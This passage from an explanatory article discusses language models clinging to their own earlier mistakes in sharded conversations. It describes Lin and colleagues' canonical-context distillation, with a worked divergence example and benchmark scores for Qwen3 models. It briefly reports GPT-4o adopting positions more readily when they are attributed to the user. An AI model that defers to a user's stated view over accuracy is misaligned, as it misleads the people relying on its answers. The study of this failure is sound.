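A direct test would take mistakes from real conversations, move them unchanged into another speaker's message, and compare the model's next answers in the two cases. It would also need to move correct replies, because a label that makes a model abandon its errors might make it abandon correct answers too. The choice of label would matter, since GPT-4o adopted a position more often when Wang and Koch attributed it to the user than to another AI. Relabelling would also give the model a false record of who said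 what, so it might thank the user for a program it wrote itself.

### Training a model to answer as if from a clean request

Adding "Wait" and tuning on corrections, as Tsui did, encourage a model to correct itself. Lin and colleagues trained models to give the answer they would have given without the earlier conversation. Their method, canonical-context distillation, has four steps:

1. The model holds a sharded conversation about a maths problem, and the researchers keep all its replies, including the mistaken ones.
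2. After the last piece arrives, the model (the "student") writes its final answer.
3. A frozen copy of the same model (the "teacher") has only the complete problem. For each token of the student's answer, the researchers calculate the probabilities the teacher would give to the next one.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If *p* stands for the student's probabilities and *q* for the teacher's, the quantity to reduce at each token is

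D(*p* ‖ *q*) = the sum, over all possible next tokens, of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*).

Suppose the student in the snowball problem gives "3" a probability of 0.8 and "5" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then D is 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.36. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, D falls to about 0.04. The penalty D is large when the student gives a high probability to an answer that the teacher gives a low probability, such as an answer left over from an earlier turn.

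Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 such conversations, all of them about maths, and compared the method with two standard ones. The table gives average scores:

| Training | Maths, complete request | Maths, sharded | Five other tasks, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Example final answers | 93.3 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Rewards for right answers | 91.3 | 74.8 | 34.9 |
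| Canonical-context distillation | 90.2 | 82.5 | 49.8 |

The model improved on tasks it had not trained on, such as writing code and database queries, so it had learned something more general than how to do maths. The gains varied more between tasks in other models. Qwen3-4B gained only 1.7 points on sharded maths, but 15.9 on the other tasks.

Training also made the model less sensitive to misleading text from either speaker. It now scored 89.3 per cent with a wrong solution planted in its own turn and 88.3 per cent with a wrong hint from the user. The training therefore did more than remove a preference for its own answers.

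This result weakens one argument for the third explanation. The teacher never has an earlier mistake in its context, so the training gives the student no examples of admitting an error, yet the student still learned to abandon wrong answers. The success of training on corrections does not prove that a lack of corrections caused the problem, because a different kind of training also reduces it.

For the same reason, the trained model may give the right answer without telling the user that it contradicts an earlier one. Lin and colleagues did not test this. They checked whether the model could still use information that appeared only in an earlier reply, and it scored 82.5 per cent both with and without that requirement. They call this check narrow, and it is still unknown whether the model can tell helpful replies from misleading ones in ordinary conversations.

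The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which users of commercial models don't have. It cannot fix mistakes that the teacher would make even when given the complete request. Because it trains only the final answer, it does not teach a model to wait or ask for missing information.
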